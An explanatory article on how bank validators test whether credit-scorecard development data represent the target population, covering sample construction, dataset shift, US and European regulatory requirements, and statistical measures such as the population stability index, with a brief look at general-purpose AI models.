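# Testing whether development data represent the target population: bank model validation and general-purpose AI models

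## Development samples, target populations and the validator's question

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and which card payments to stop. A bank builds such a model from past cases with known outcomes, then uses it to predict the outcomes of new cases. The predictions are useful only if the past cases resemble the new ones, so a reviewer who did not help build the model checks this before the bank relies on it. Representativeness is how closely the sample of past cases resembles the population on which the bank will use the model, in the respects that matter for that use.

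Testing whether development data represent the target population has a clear meaning when a model does one job for one kind of customer. Its meaning is much less clear for a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, which its developer did not build for any particular population. A scorecard for personal loans is the simplest example of what the test involves.

A scorecard is a list of facts about an applicant, with points for each possible answer. The total ranks applicants by their risk of not repaying. In SAS's *Intelligent Credit Scoring* (2017), a handbook for lenders, Naeem Siddiqi writes that a scorecard usually has between 8 and 15 facts. He stresses that the total gives the odds for everyone with that score and does not identify which of them will default.

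### From applications to a development sample

In this invented example, a US bank lends individuals between $2,000 and $25,000 through its branches and wants a new scorecard for early 2027. The scorecard's builders start from the 40,000 applications the bank received in 2024.

Model developers may use only information available on the application date. For someone who applied on 12 March 2024, they use income, debts and credit record as of that day. They must exclude a missed first payment in May, however well it predicts default, because the bank won't have that information about a new applicant.

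Next, the builders observe repayment over a set period. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, uses two snapshots of each consumer's credit file, taken 24 months apart (*Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*). The earlier snapshot supplies the facts used to predict repayment, and the later one shows whether the consumer paid. FICO leaves out anyone with no repayment to observe in between. The invented bank also waits 24 months, so it cannot use a loan from December 2024 until December 2026.

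The bank must also define default. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, lists the usual signs of a "bad" account in *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter of its credit card examination manual. At a mainstream lender, these include payments 90 days or more late and a debt that the lender has written off. Definitions differ between banks, especially between those that lend to customers with strong credit records (prime) and those that lend to customers with weak ones (subprime). The invented bank counts a loan as a default if, within the 24 months, the borrower falls 90 days behind or the bank writes the loan off.

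Of the 40,000 applicants, the bank rejected 14,000 and another 2,000 turned down its offer, which leaves 24,000 loans. From these, the builders exclude 300 loans to the bank's own staff, 200 obtained by fraud and 1,500 to "indeterminates", borrowers who, for example, fell 60 days behind and then caught up. Excluding indeterminates is common, but *The Credit Scoring Problem*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that it biases the estimated risk. It does so because some new applicants will become indeterminates, and the scorecard has to score them too.

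That leaves 22,000 loans, of which 1,320 (6%) defaulted. These 22,000 loans are the development sample, the cases with known outcomes from which the bank builds its model.

The sample comfortably exceeds the FDIC chapter's rule of thumb of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The rejected applicants are used for reject inference, which is any method that uses applicants whose repayment nobody observed. Half the accounts in a sample at those minimums would be defaulters, a much larger share than in a real loan book. This does little harm because builders can correct the proportions afterwards by weighting, so a sample can be representative without having the same proportions as the population.

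### The people the scorecard will score

The target population is all the cases the bank will apply the model to. For this scorecard, it is close to what lenders call the through-the-door population, meaning everyone who applies for a loan, whether the bank accepts or rejects them. The two differ if, for example, the bank has a fixed rule to reject undischarged bankrupts before scoring. Bankrupts who apply are then in the through-the-door population but not in the target population.

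Compared with that population, the development sample has two obvious defects. It contains only people the bank chose to lend to, and it is old. The applications date from 2024, and the scorecard may still be in use in 2030. Bennett (2005), in *Under-exposed*, a conference abstract from the credit bureau Experian's scoring business, noted that waiting more than two years for defaults to emerge makes the labels more reliable, but by then the sample may no longer resemble current applicants. Bennett proposed comparing fully aged samples with samples that had as little as six or twelve months of repayment history. A younger sample is closer to today's applicants, but some borrowers labelled good in it will default later.

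Nobody can sample future applicants, so in practice the reviewer uses the most recent applications as a stand-in and considers what the bank knows about its plans. If the bank intends to start lending to subprime customers, last year's applicants are the wrong comparison. The FDIC chapter advises banks not to rely on a model developed solely for products offered to prime borrowers for such lending.

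### What the validator reviews, and when

A validator assesses whether a model is fit for its stated use and is independent of the people who built it. The validator may be a bank employee, an auditor with technical skills or an outside consultant. US regulators want validators to provide "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know enough to find the model's faults, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

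The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April 2026, divides validation into three components. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design and construction, including its assumptions and its builders' judgements and selection of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what then happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

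Whether the development sample suits the target population is a question of conceptual soundness, so the validator can examine it before the scorecard has scored any real applicants. In January 2027 the validator can compare the incomes, debts and credit records in the 22,000 loans with those in the 2026 applications. After launch, monitoring repeats a similar comparison every month or quarter, often with the population stability index (PSI), which summarises how far the shares of cases in each band differ between two samples. But monitoring checks for changes in applicants since launch, while the design review covers whether the builders chose suitable data to begin with. A scorecard built on a bad sample can pass its monitoring for years if applicants remain as unlike the sample as they were on the first day. Outcomes take longer to observe, since the loans of mid-2027 complete their 24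 months only in mid-2029, when the bank has already been lending on the scorecard for two years.

Builders can test outcomes earlier by setting aside part of the development sample, scoring it with the finished model and checking whether the borrowers who defaulted were rated as high risk. This can reveal that the model was fitted to chance patterns in the data. It cannot reveal a fault that runs through the whole sample, because the held-out loans come from the same pool of accepted borrowers. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing credit models only on accepted applicants overstates how well they will perform on everyone who applies.

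### Four ways a sample can mislead

Here *x* stands for an applicant's recorded characteristics and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. A scorecard estimates P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability that someone with those characteristics will default. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) defines "dataset shift" as any difference between the joint distribution of *x* and *y* in the training data and their joint distribution in the data the model is used on.

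The standard taxonomy distinguishes covariate shift, concept shift and prior-probability shift. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits it to Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012. In prior-probability shift, the overall share of defaulters changes while the distribution of characteristics within each group, defaulters and payers, stays the same. By Bayes' rule, this also changes P(*y* | *x*), so for a scorecard it amounts to a change in the relation between characteristics and default. Lenders need two more categories because their past decisions determine whose outcomes they see.

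**A different mix of cases (covariate shift).** The bank starts taking applications online, and more people with short credit records apply. The mix P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. If 14% of borrowers with short records and 4% of those with long ones default, and short records make up a fifth of the development sample, the average default rate is 6%. If short records make up half of the new applicants, the rate is 9%, although the scorecard's estimate for each group is as accurate as before. The standard correction weights each old case by the ratio of its frequency in the target population to its frequency in the sample, here 2.5 for short records and 0.625 for long ones. The shift does real damage when the sample contained few cases like the new applicants. Wang (2026), a model validator at Citigroup, notes in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*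 that a well-specified model can then predict worse even though the underlying relation has not changed.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between characteristics and default. After a jump in unemployment, for example, people with the same incomes and debts as the borrowers of 2024 may default more often. Comparing characteristics cannot detect this change, since the applicants' characteristics may be identical. Validators can detect it only from outcomes, which arrive late.

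Covariate and concept shift are easier to separate in theory than in loan data. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift: as pay rises across the economy, an old model that relies on income slowly fails. But if a salary of $40,000 now marks a poorer household than it used to, the relation between income and default has changed too. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) reports something similar in data from Experian's Latin American laboratory. The shift in consumers' characteristics and the total shift had both been growing, but they diverged after February 2020. The researchers speculate that pandemic relief from banks and credit bureaus was the cause.

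**Outcomes missing through selection.** In 2024 the branch staff interviewed applicants and rejected some on impressions that nobody recorded. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same recorded characteristics *x*, and 100 of them would default. The staff judge risk well, so the 300 applicants they reject include 60 of the future defaulters. The development sample then shows 40 defaults in 700 loans, or 5.7%, while the true rate among all 1,000 is 10%. A scorecard that replaces the interview will lend to all 1,000 on an estimate that is too low, and a larger sample gathered in the same way would not correct it. If the staff had decided only on recorded characteristics, the default rate at each *x* would have been right and selection would have changed only the mix of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues give a realistic example of harmful selection, in which staff override the scorecard to reject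 applicants who have a court judgment for debt against them, but the model's data have no field for such judgments.

**Cases absent altogether (lack of support).** The bank lent to no self-employed applicants in 2024 but plans to start lending to them in 2027. These applicants are outside the support of the 2024 sample, which is the range of cases it contains, however rarely. Weighting can't correct for their absence, because each weight is the frequency in the target population divided by the frequency in the sample, and here the sample frequency is zero. Any score for these applicants extrapolates from borrowers who were not self-employed.

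Gaps of this kind can be large. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. Only 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. Another 180,903 applications, 46% of the total, had recorded credit scores below 660, the lender's minimum, and none led to a loan. The recorded characteristics of borrowers and rejected applicants were also not strictly comparable. The file holds the amount requested for a rejected applicant, but for a borrower it can hold a lower amount that the lender's credit department set.

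The gap can affect which model a bank would choose. Mansouri compared candidate models by their average error on the worst-predicted 5% of cases, where lower is better. Among accepted borrowers, a simple regression that counted each default twice scored 0.661, while gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, scored 0.795. On estimates for all applicants, the order reversed, and the regression scored 0.813 while boosting scored 0.733. Those estimates extrapolate to people who never got a loan, so I would not take them as proof that boosting is better, but they are good evidence that a ranking among accepted borrowers may not hold for everyone who applies.

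### A model built for no one population

Every step so far has relied on the scorecard having a single use. The builders knew whom it would score, so they could choose past cases that resembled those people, and the validator could identify where the cases differed from them.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks not fixed in advance. Suppose the same bank uses one to read applicants' bank statements and write a summary for the loan officer. A law firm may use the same model to draft a contract, and a student may use it to learn chemistry. Its developer did not assemble the training text as a sample of loan applicants, and most of that text has no outcome comparable to a loan's repayment or default. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators excluded generative AI from the scope of their April 2026 guidance, calling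 it novel and rapidly evolving, and left each bank to determine suitable controls.

The validator still has to decide whether the bank can rely on those summaries. The right comparison for the model's development sample could be the cases in this one use or the whole mix of requests the model receives from all its users. The comparison may also be unnecessary, if broad training and direct tests of the model's performance can serve the same purpose.

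## What bank rules require of development data

Several bank rules require lenders to demonstrate that their data are representative. The rules vary widely in detail, from one sentence in the Basel standard for capital models to eighteen numbered paragraphs in the European guidelines. They also differ over whom the sample should resemble, which is credit applicants under US consumer law and existing borrowers under capital rules.

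### Regulation B and the use of age

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. Age is one of the characteristics the Act protects, but a lender may still use it as a predictor if its scorecard meets a definition in the regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, which issues the regulation, calls a qualifying scorecard an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system". It must meet four conditions:

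1. Its data come from comparing good and bad credit risks among people who applied "within a reasonable preceding period of time".
2. Its purpose is to evaluate applicants' creditworthiness in the legitimate business interests of the lender using it, such as keeping bad debts down.
3. Its builders developed and validated it by accepted statistical principles.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

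The condition on data comes close to requiring a recent sample of the through-the-door population, but it is loosely worded. The regulation does not define "reasonable" in years, so the invented bank described earlier would have to argue that applications from 2024 are recent enough for a scorecard launched in 2027. The definition also does not explain how a lender should classify applicants it rejected, whose repayment nobody observed. The bank could argue that its 22,000 loans are enough, because both the borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted were once applicants.

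According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, the definition exists to determine which systems may use age as a predictive factor. Even those systems may not count being 62 or older against an applicant. Any other system is "judgmental", and its user may consider age only to determine some "pertinent element of creditworthiness". A lender can therefore keep using a scorecard that ignores age even if it fails the definition, so Regulation B does not impose a general duty to have representative data.

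The definition is stricter about scorecards that a lender buys or builds from other lenders' data. The lender must validate such a scorecard on its own credit experience once it has enough. If the scorecard fails, it loses its status "for that creditor", but it may keep that status for other lenders. The drafters thus treated soundness as a relation between a scorecard and the lender using it, and validators think of representativeness in the same way.

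The commentary sets no timetable for revalidation. It gives two examples of how a lender might do it: calculating the delinquency rate in each score interval, or checking whether recent applications differ from the applicant population used to validate the system.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the definition. Its final rule, published in the Federal Register, reissued the commentary on scoring systems and kept the passages on revalidation. It removed a warning that neutral factors in a scorecard could be challenged under the "effects test", which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever the lender intended. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule on 27 May 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. Their suit concerns discrimination liability, the discouragement of applicants and special lending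 programmes, so the definition should stand even if they win.

### Capital rules and the bank's existing borrowers

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank can, with its supervisor's permission, calculate the required amount partly from its own models. The main inputs are the probability of default (PD), here the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and loss given default (LGD), the share of the debt that the bank then loses. Lower estimates reduce the capital required, so a bank has a financial reason to prefer data that make its borrowers look safe.

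The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standard, which its members then write into their own law. The requirement on data goes back to the Basel II accord of 2004. The current text, *IRB approach*, requires a bank to demonstrate that the data behind a model are "representative of the population of the bank's actual borrowers or facilities", where a facility is a loan or credit line. If a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its methods secret, the vendor and the bank must still satisfy the supervisor.

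A bank that falls short has to agree a plan for returning to compliance or show that the failing is immaterial. Otherwise the supervisor will reconsider the bank's permission to use the approach, and may consider requiring extra capital in the meantime.

The committee also warns that the age of loans can distort default rates. In some countries, defaults peak several years after a loan begins. If a bank has grown quickly, many of its loans are new, and a default rate taken from them will be too low. Banks should compare the age of the loans in their data with the age of the loans on their books, and add a margin of conservatism to their estimates where the two don't match.

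The European Union put these standards into its Capital Requirements Regulation, which is binding law. Article 174 requires the data used to build a model to be representative. Article 179 requires the data used to set the level of the estimates to be comparable with the bank's own exposures (its loans and other credit risks). When banks pool their data, the pool must be representative of the portfolio each bank uses it for.

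The Basel and EU texts both use existing borrowers as the standard of comparison for development data. This is right for calculating capital, because a bank needs capital only against loans it has made. But the Basel Committee also requires IRB banks to give their ratings an essential role in approving credit, where the target population is everyone who applies. A development sample of accepted borrowers can closely resemble the existing loan book because both exclude rejected applicants. A close match is therefore much stronger evidence that the model suits the capital calculation than that it suits the lending decision.

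### The European guidelines on building a model

The most detailed rules on development data are in the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). The authority wrote them after finding that banks' capital requirements differed for reasons unrelated to risk, including different modelling choices. EU supervisors must follow the guidelines or explain why they do not, and banks must make every effort to comply.

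The guidelines divide estimation into two stages. In model development, the bank finds characteristics that distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones and uses them to rank borrowers or sort them into grades. In calibration, it attaches a probability of default to each grade. The bank must assess representativeness separately at each stage. For development, it compares its data in four respects with the "application portfolio", the loans the model currently covers.

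The bank checks whether the model's scope of application, meaning the kinds of borrower it covers, changed during the years the data span. For example, if a model for salaried employees was extended to the self-employed in 2021, the bank compares the relevant characteristics from before and after the change with each other, and then with those of today's portfolio.

**Definition of default.** If a bank used to count a loan as defaulted at 180 days past due and now does so at 90, it must adjust its older records to match the new definition. The ranking model may use a different definition from the regulatory one, as long as this does not make the model worse at distinguishing higher risks from lower ones.

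The bank compares the spread and range of the main risk characteristics, such as income or existing debt, in the development sample and the current portfolio. The sample must adequately reflect the range of values in the portfolio, which amounts to a check for the lack of support described earlier. The sample's shares of defaulters and non-defaulters may differ from the portfolio's, but the bank must have enough of each and document the difference.

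The bank looks for changes in its lending standards, its debt recovery policies and the relevant law, such as a new insolvency statute. Borrowers who passed a lenient check in 2016 may not represent those who passed a strict one in 2023, even if their recorded incomes are the same.

If the bank finds that the sample differs materially from the target population in a main characteristic, it can switch to another sample, use only part of the current one, or include the characteristic in the model. Including it often wastes the least data. As with the short credit records in the earlier example, a different mix does little harm if the model accounts for the characteristic and the sample has enough cases of each kind.

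### Why calibration keeps the unrepresentative data

For calibration, the bank makes the same four comparisons and adds a fifth, with current and foreseeable economic or market conditions. A recession raises the default rate of nearly all borrowers. Their ranking may change little, but a probability of default estimated only from boom years will be too low. The bank therefore calibrates to the long-run average of one-year default rates, and the period it averages over must reflect how much those rates are likely to vary.

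Some comparisons also become stricter or looser. The definition of default must now be the regulatory one, while the ranges of the risk characteristics need only be comparable enough not to bias the estimate.

The biggest difference is in how the bank handles a mismatch. It may drop unrepresentative cases when developing the model, but not when calculating the observed average default rate, which must include every relevant observation from the historical period. If that average is biased for today's portfolio, the bank makes an "appropriate adjustment" to correct it, then adds a margin of conservatism for the remaining uncertainty.

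For example, a hypothetical European bank has ten years of data, from 2015 to 2024. Its yearly default rate averaged 3.6% in the first five years and 2.4% in the last five, so the observed average is 3.0%. At the start of 2020 it stopped lending to people with very high debts, and few such borrowers remain on its books.

The bank may build the ranking from only the loans made since 2020, but it must start from 3.0% when it sets the level. It can then examine the earlier borrowers who would have passed today's debt limit. If their default rate was also 3.0%, the corrected ten-year average is the mean of 3.0% and 2.4%, or 2.7%. The bank may leave out the highly indebted borrowers here because it is measuring the size of a correction and has already reported the full average.

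The margin has three components, which the bank adds together:

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A: faults in data or methods | Income records missing for some loans from 2015 | 0.1 |
| B: changes in lending standards, policies or markets, and other sources | Doubt about how well the correction for the debt limit works | 0.2 |
| C: general estimation error | A limited number of borrowers and years | 0.1 |

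The final estimate is 2.7% plus 0.4 points, or 3.1%. If the bank had discarded the first five years as unrepresentative, its estimate would have been 2.4% before any margin, and it would have needed less capital.

The remedies differ because a badly chosen development sample worsens only the ranking, while calibration still ties the overall level to the full record. If a bank could also choose its calibration data, it could discard its worst years as unusual, since bad years nearly always are in some respect. The European Banking Authority wanted capital requirements to rest on objective figures that supervisors could compare across banks, so it gave banks much more freedom over the ranking than over the level.

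The adjustment can move an estimate up or down, but the margin can never lower it. Components A and B of the margin may fall to zero once the bank has fixed the underlying faults, but C must always be above zero. The bank also needs a plan to fix the faults, because holding a margin does not remove the need for better data. This arrangement seems sensible for moderate mismatches, but it helps less when a portfolio contains borrowers unlike any in the records, since the bank then has little evidence for estimating either the adjustment or the margin. The authority also warns against estimates distorted by excessive adjustments.

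### Pandemic data, credit lines and the United Kingdom

Payment holidays and state support during the pandemic kept many borrowers from defaulting in 2020 and 2021, although their finances had worsened. In June 2022 the authority published principles on the representativeness of data affected by the pandemic. Under the 2017 guidelines, a bank may leave out 2020 and 2021 when it builds its ranking, but it has to keep them in the observed average and correct for any bias, which here probably means raising the estimate.

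The 2017 guidelines do not cover credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will have drawn by the time of default. These factors have their own representativeness problem. If a bank has since begun cutting the limits of struggling customers, it can expect them to draw less than its past defaulters did. The authority published draft guidelines on conversion factors for consultation in July 2025.

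The United Kingdom inherited the EU articles when it left the Union. In 2023, its Prudential Regulation Authority published model risk principles that added a broader expectation. Under these principles, banks should demonstrate that development data represent the portfolios, products, assets or customer base for which they intend to use the model. For a lending scorecard, this wording fits the validator's question better than "actual borrowers" does, because the intended use includes people who have not yet borrowed. The principles also expect banks that use substitute data because they lack representative data to document that use and have it validated.

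### The United States after April 2026

US guidance on model risk applies to all of a bank's models, whether or not they are used to calculate capital requirements. From 2011 until April 2026, the main text was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. Developers were to show that their data suited the model. If the data did not represent the bank's portfolio, the bank was to track and analyse the problem so that users knew the model's limits. The letter stressed this for outside data and for new products. A bank buying a model was to find out what data the vendor had used and assess how well they represented its own situation.

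SR 26-2, the letter that replaced it, has no equivalent passage. In it, the Federal Reserve and other regulators give more general advice. They advise developers to start by clearly stating the model's purpose, which then guides the choice of data. Testing may include critically assessing the data's quality and relevance, and monitoring should account for changes in that relevance. For a vendor's model, sound practice includes understanding the development data, though the regulators acknowledge that the vendor may not provide the data. They also advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

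A validator can still use these passages to argue for the comparison, since data about a different sort of borrower can hardly be relevant to a scorecard's purpose. But the validator now has to argue from relevance, whereas SR 11-7 included a sentence about data that did not represent the portfolio.

The SR 26-2 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to some smaller ones that rely heavily on models.

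The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the same bulletin, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, along with the appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. It also rescinded the model risk booklet in the handbook for examiners. For national banks, general principles thus replaced guidance written specifically for scorecards.

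### Generative AI and the choice of test

The exclusion of generative AI described earlier is in a footnote to SR 26-2, which also excludes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Other kinds of AI remain covered, so the guidance applies to a scorecard built from thousands of decision trees but not to a large language model. The tool from the previous section that summarises bank statements might have been excluded anyway, because the regulators define a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and the tool produces text. The footnote matters more if a bank uses a language model to estimate an applicant's probability of default, because the guidance does not apply even though the output is a quantitative estimate. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic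 AI.

The definition in Regulation B has no such exception. To score applicants using a language model with age among its inputs, a lender would need a system based on an empirical comparison of recent applicants. A general collection of text from books and websites does not seem to qualify. The lender could check the model's scores against its own borrowers' repayment, but that would address only the conditions on validation, not the condition on the source of the data.

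Even for an ordinary scorecard, none of these rules prescribes a statistical test or a threshold for failing one. The CFPB offers population stability only as an example. The European Banking Authority mentions cluster analysis (sorting cases into groups of similar ones) "or similar techniques", but only for changes in a model's scope. Its guidelines require each bank's internal policies to name the tests and metrics for development and calibration separately, and to describe a qualitative method for when no test is possible.

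It makes sense to let banks choose the test, because one that works for two million credit card holders may be useless for a portfolio of 300 shipping companies. But two banks with identical data can then reach opposite conclusions, and a bank can choose a test it expects to pass. Requiring a written policy reduces that risk, because a supervisor can ask why the bank chose that test and whether it used the same one last year.

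## How validators measure the difference between two samples

The rules leave the choice of test to the bank, and the usual choice is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, a validator sorts both samples into the same bands, such as ranges of income or of total score, and compares the share of cases in each band. If a band holds a share *e* of the development sample and a share *a* of the current one, then

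PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

where Σ means adding up over all the bands and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share has stayed the same. Otherwise it adds a positive amount, whether the share rose or fell, because *a* − *e* and ln(*a* / *e*) always have the same sign.

Suppose the invented bank sorts people into five bands by score and compares its development sample with recent applicants.

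| Score band | Development share (*e*) | Current share (*a*) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* / *e*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 10% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | −0.05 | −0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | −0.03 | −0.163 | 0.005 |
| 5 (safest) | 10% | 8% | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.004 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.047 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means the population has not changed enough to matter, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. With a PSI of 0.047, the bank's applicants count as stable. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the thresholds to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis and calls the thresholds arbitrary. Banks still use them widely, and software companies still support the index.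 MathWorks added its function *risk.validation.populationStabilityIndex* only in the 2026 release of MATLAB.

The PSI does not depend on whether the new applicants are riskier or safer. If the default rates in the five bands are 15%, 9%, 5%, 3% and 1%, the average default rate is 6.0% in the development sample and 6.8% among current applicants. If the same shares ran in the opposite order, from the safest band to the riskiest, the average would fall from 6.0% to 5.4%. The PSI would be 0.047 in both cases.

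### How sample size changes the meaning of a PSI

Two samples from the same population will differ a little by chance, so their PSI will be above zero. When the shares are close, ln(*a* / *e*) is roughly (*a* − *e*) / *e*, so each band contributes about (*a* − *e*)² / *e*, which has the same form as a term in Pearson's chi-square statistic. With *N* cases in one sample, *M* in the other and no real change, the PSI therefore behaves roughly like (1/*N* + 1/*M*) times a chi-square variable. The variable has one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands, because the shares must sum to 1.

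With four degrees of freedom, a chi-square variable exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. This gives a limit for the PSI that chance alone would rarely exceed:

| Cases in each sample | 95% limit for the PSI with five bands |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 |
| 100,000 | 0.00019 |

The bank's value of 0.047 could easily be due to chance if each sample had 100 cases. With 1,000 cases in each, the same value is strong evidence of a real change, even though it is less than half the lower customary threshold.

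Simulations confirm the problem for both small and large samples. Potgieter and colleagues drew samples of 50 cases from a population that had not changed. With ten bands, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the draws, so a bank following the custom would often have rebuilt a sound model. With five bands, it reached 0.25 in 2% of the draws. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) ran a million simulations at each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 cases to a million. When the population had not changed, the PSI never reached even 0.10.

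Potgieter and colleagues also fault the 0.25 threshold because samples of 500 almost never reached it after a moderate shift. This objection is weaker because the true PSI in that simulation was 0.1. A large sample should therefore produce a value near 0.1, which is around the point where validators customarily investigate anyway.

The PSI also depends on the choice of bands. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bands each held 10% of the development sample, while their shares of the current sample alternated between 5% and 15%. The PSI was 0.275, high enough to warrant rebuilding the model. Merging adjacent bands in pairs left five bands, each holding 20% of both samples, and the PSI fell to zero. An empty band can instead exaggerate a difference, because if a band holds no development cases and a single current one, the formula divides by zero and the PSI is infinite. A validator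 should therefore fix the bands before seeing the current data, or at least report the PSI under another reasonable choice of bands.

### Chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

One remedy is to replace the fixed thresholds with a statistical test such as the chi-square test, which compares the number of current cases in each band with the number expected if nothing had changed. It squares each difference, divides by the expected number and adds up the results. If the bank treats its development shares as exact, the shares in the example give a total of 5.2 for 100 current applicants, which is below the limit of 9.49. For 1,000 applicants with the same shares, the total is 52, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change.

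The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses running totals instead. In the development sample, 10% of cases are in the riskiest band, 30% in the riskiest two and 70% in the riskiest three. In the current sample, the figures are 15%, 40% and 75%. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two running totals, here 10 percentage points. For a continuous characteristic such as income, the validator can run the test without creating bands. The test does not suit a characteristic whose categories have no natural order, such as application channel (branch, online or phone).

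Both tests check whether the two populations are exactly the same, which they almost never are, so with enough data they will detect differences that no lender cares about. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of the development sample was male, and at review the share was 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected this real but trivial change with a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 700 samples if nothing had changed. This problem is common because South African banks can score more than 10,000 applicants a month for a single new product.

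Replacing the PSI limits of 0.10 and 0.25 with the chi-square limits in the table above has the same drawback. Du Pisanie and Visagie lowered one band's share of cases from 10% to 9.5% and raised another's from 10% to 10.5%. With 100,000 cases, the PSI exceeded its 5% limit in nearly every simulation.

### Deciding how much change to tolerate

Several replacements for the PSI start from the amount of change a bank will accept. Du Pisanie and Visagie take the largest relative change in any band, |*a* − *e*| / *e*, and compare it with a tolerance that the bank chooses according to how much money depends on the scorecard. Their example uses 20%. Chance can push the observed change above the tolerance even when the true change is within it, so they used simulation to calculate limits for the observed change. With ten bands, the limit is 43% for 1,000 cases and 22% for 100,000.

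The 2023 review by du Pisanie and colleagues adds two measures that do not depend on sample size. The first is an effect size, which divides the change in each band by √(*e*(1 − *e*)) and averages the results, weighted by *e*. The second is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. An overlap of 90% means the samples would match if 10% of the cases moved to other bands, which is easy to explain to a manager.

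Applied to the bank's five bands, these measures lead to different conclusions:

| Measure | Value | Limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.047 | 0.10 | Stable |
| Largest relative change | 50% | 20% | Changed, if the sample is large |
| Effect size | 0.104 | 0.1 | Changed, narrowly |
| Overlap | 90% | None proposed | For the bank to judge |

The review tested the measures on simulated data with ten characteristics and 10,000 customers. In one simulation, the researchers moved about 5% of customers between groups in six of the characteristics. The average predicted probability of default rose from 9.9% to 10.7%, a large increase for a lender with thin margins. None of the six characteristics had a PSI above 0.025, so all six counted as stable. The overlap for each was between 93% and 96%, which implies that 4% to 7% of customers had moved, close to the actual change.

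The other measures also had faults. The relative change for income was 24%, above the 20% tolerance, although the researchers had not changed its distribution. One income group held only about 3% of customers, so a small chance difference in that group produced a large relative change. The researchers detected all six changes with the effect size only when they lowered its threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, so their replacement also relies on a threshold chosen by judgement.

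Potgieter and colleagues propose the Population Resemblance Statistic, which is Pearson's chi-square divided by the number of current cases. A bank sets a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any band's share, and a larger tolerance *M*δ. The statistic then falls into one of three zones, in which the bank keeps using the model, watches it more closely or rebuilds it. The limits between the zones allow for chance and for the number of bands.

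However, their recommended δ is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bands, they set δ at 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 borrowers in a band of 500. In one of their South African examples of this size, the bands held between 440 and 572 borrowers. The statistic indicated a rebuild, although moving fewer than 3% of the borrowers would have made the bands equal. This seems far too strict, and it brings back the large-sample problem that the tolerance was meant to remove.

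The same paper contains a better basis for choosing δ. If no band's share moves by more than δ, the average probability of default cannot move by more than δ times the sum of the bands' default rates. In the bank's example, those rates sum to 33%. A bank that can accept a change of half a percentage point in its average default rate should therefore set δ at about 1.5 points, however many applicants it has. The actual shifts of 5 points far exceed that limit.

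### Changes that make predictions less certain

Some changes in the mix of applicants make prediction easier. If a bank tightens its lending standards, it loses its most unusual borrowers, and the rest resemble the typical cases in the development sample. The population stability index (PSI) rises, even though the bank is now applying the model to the kinds of borrowers most common in that sample.

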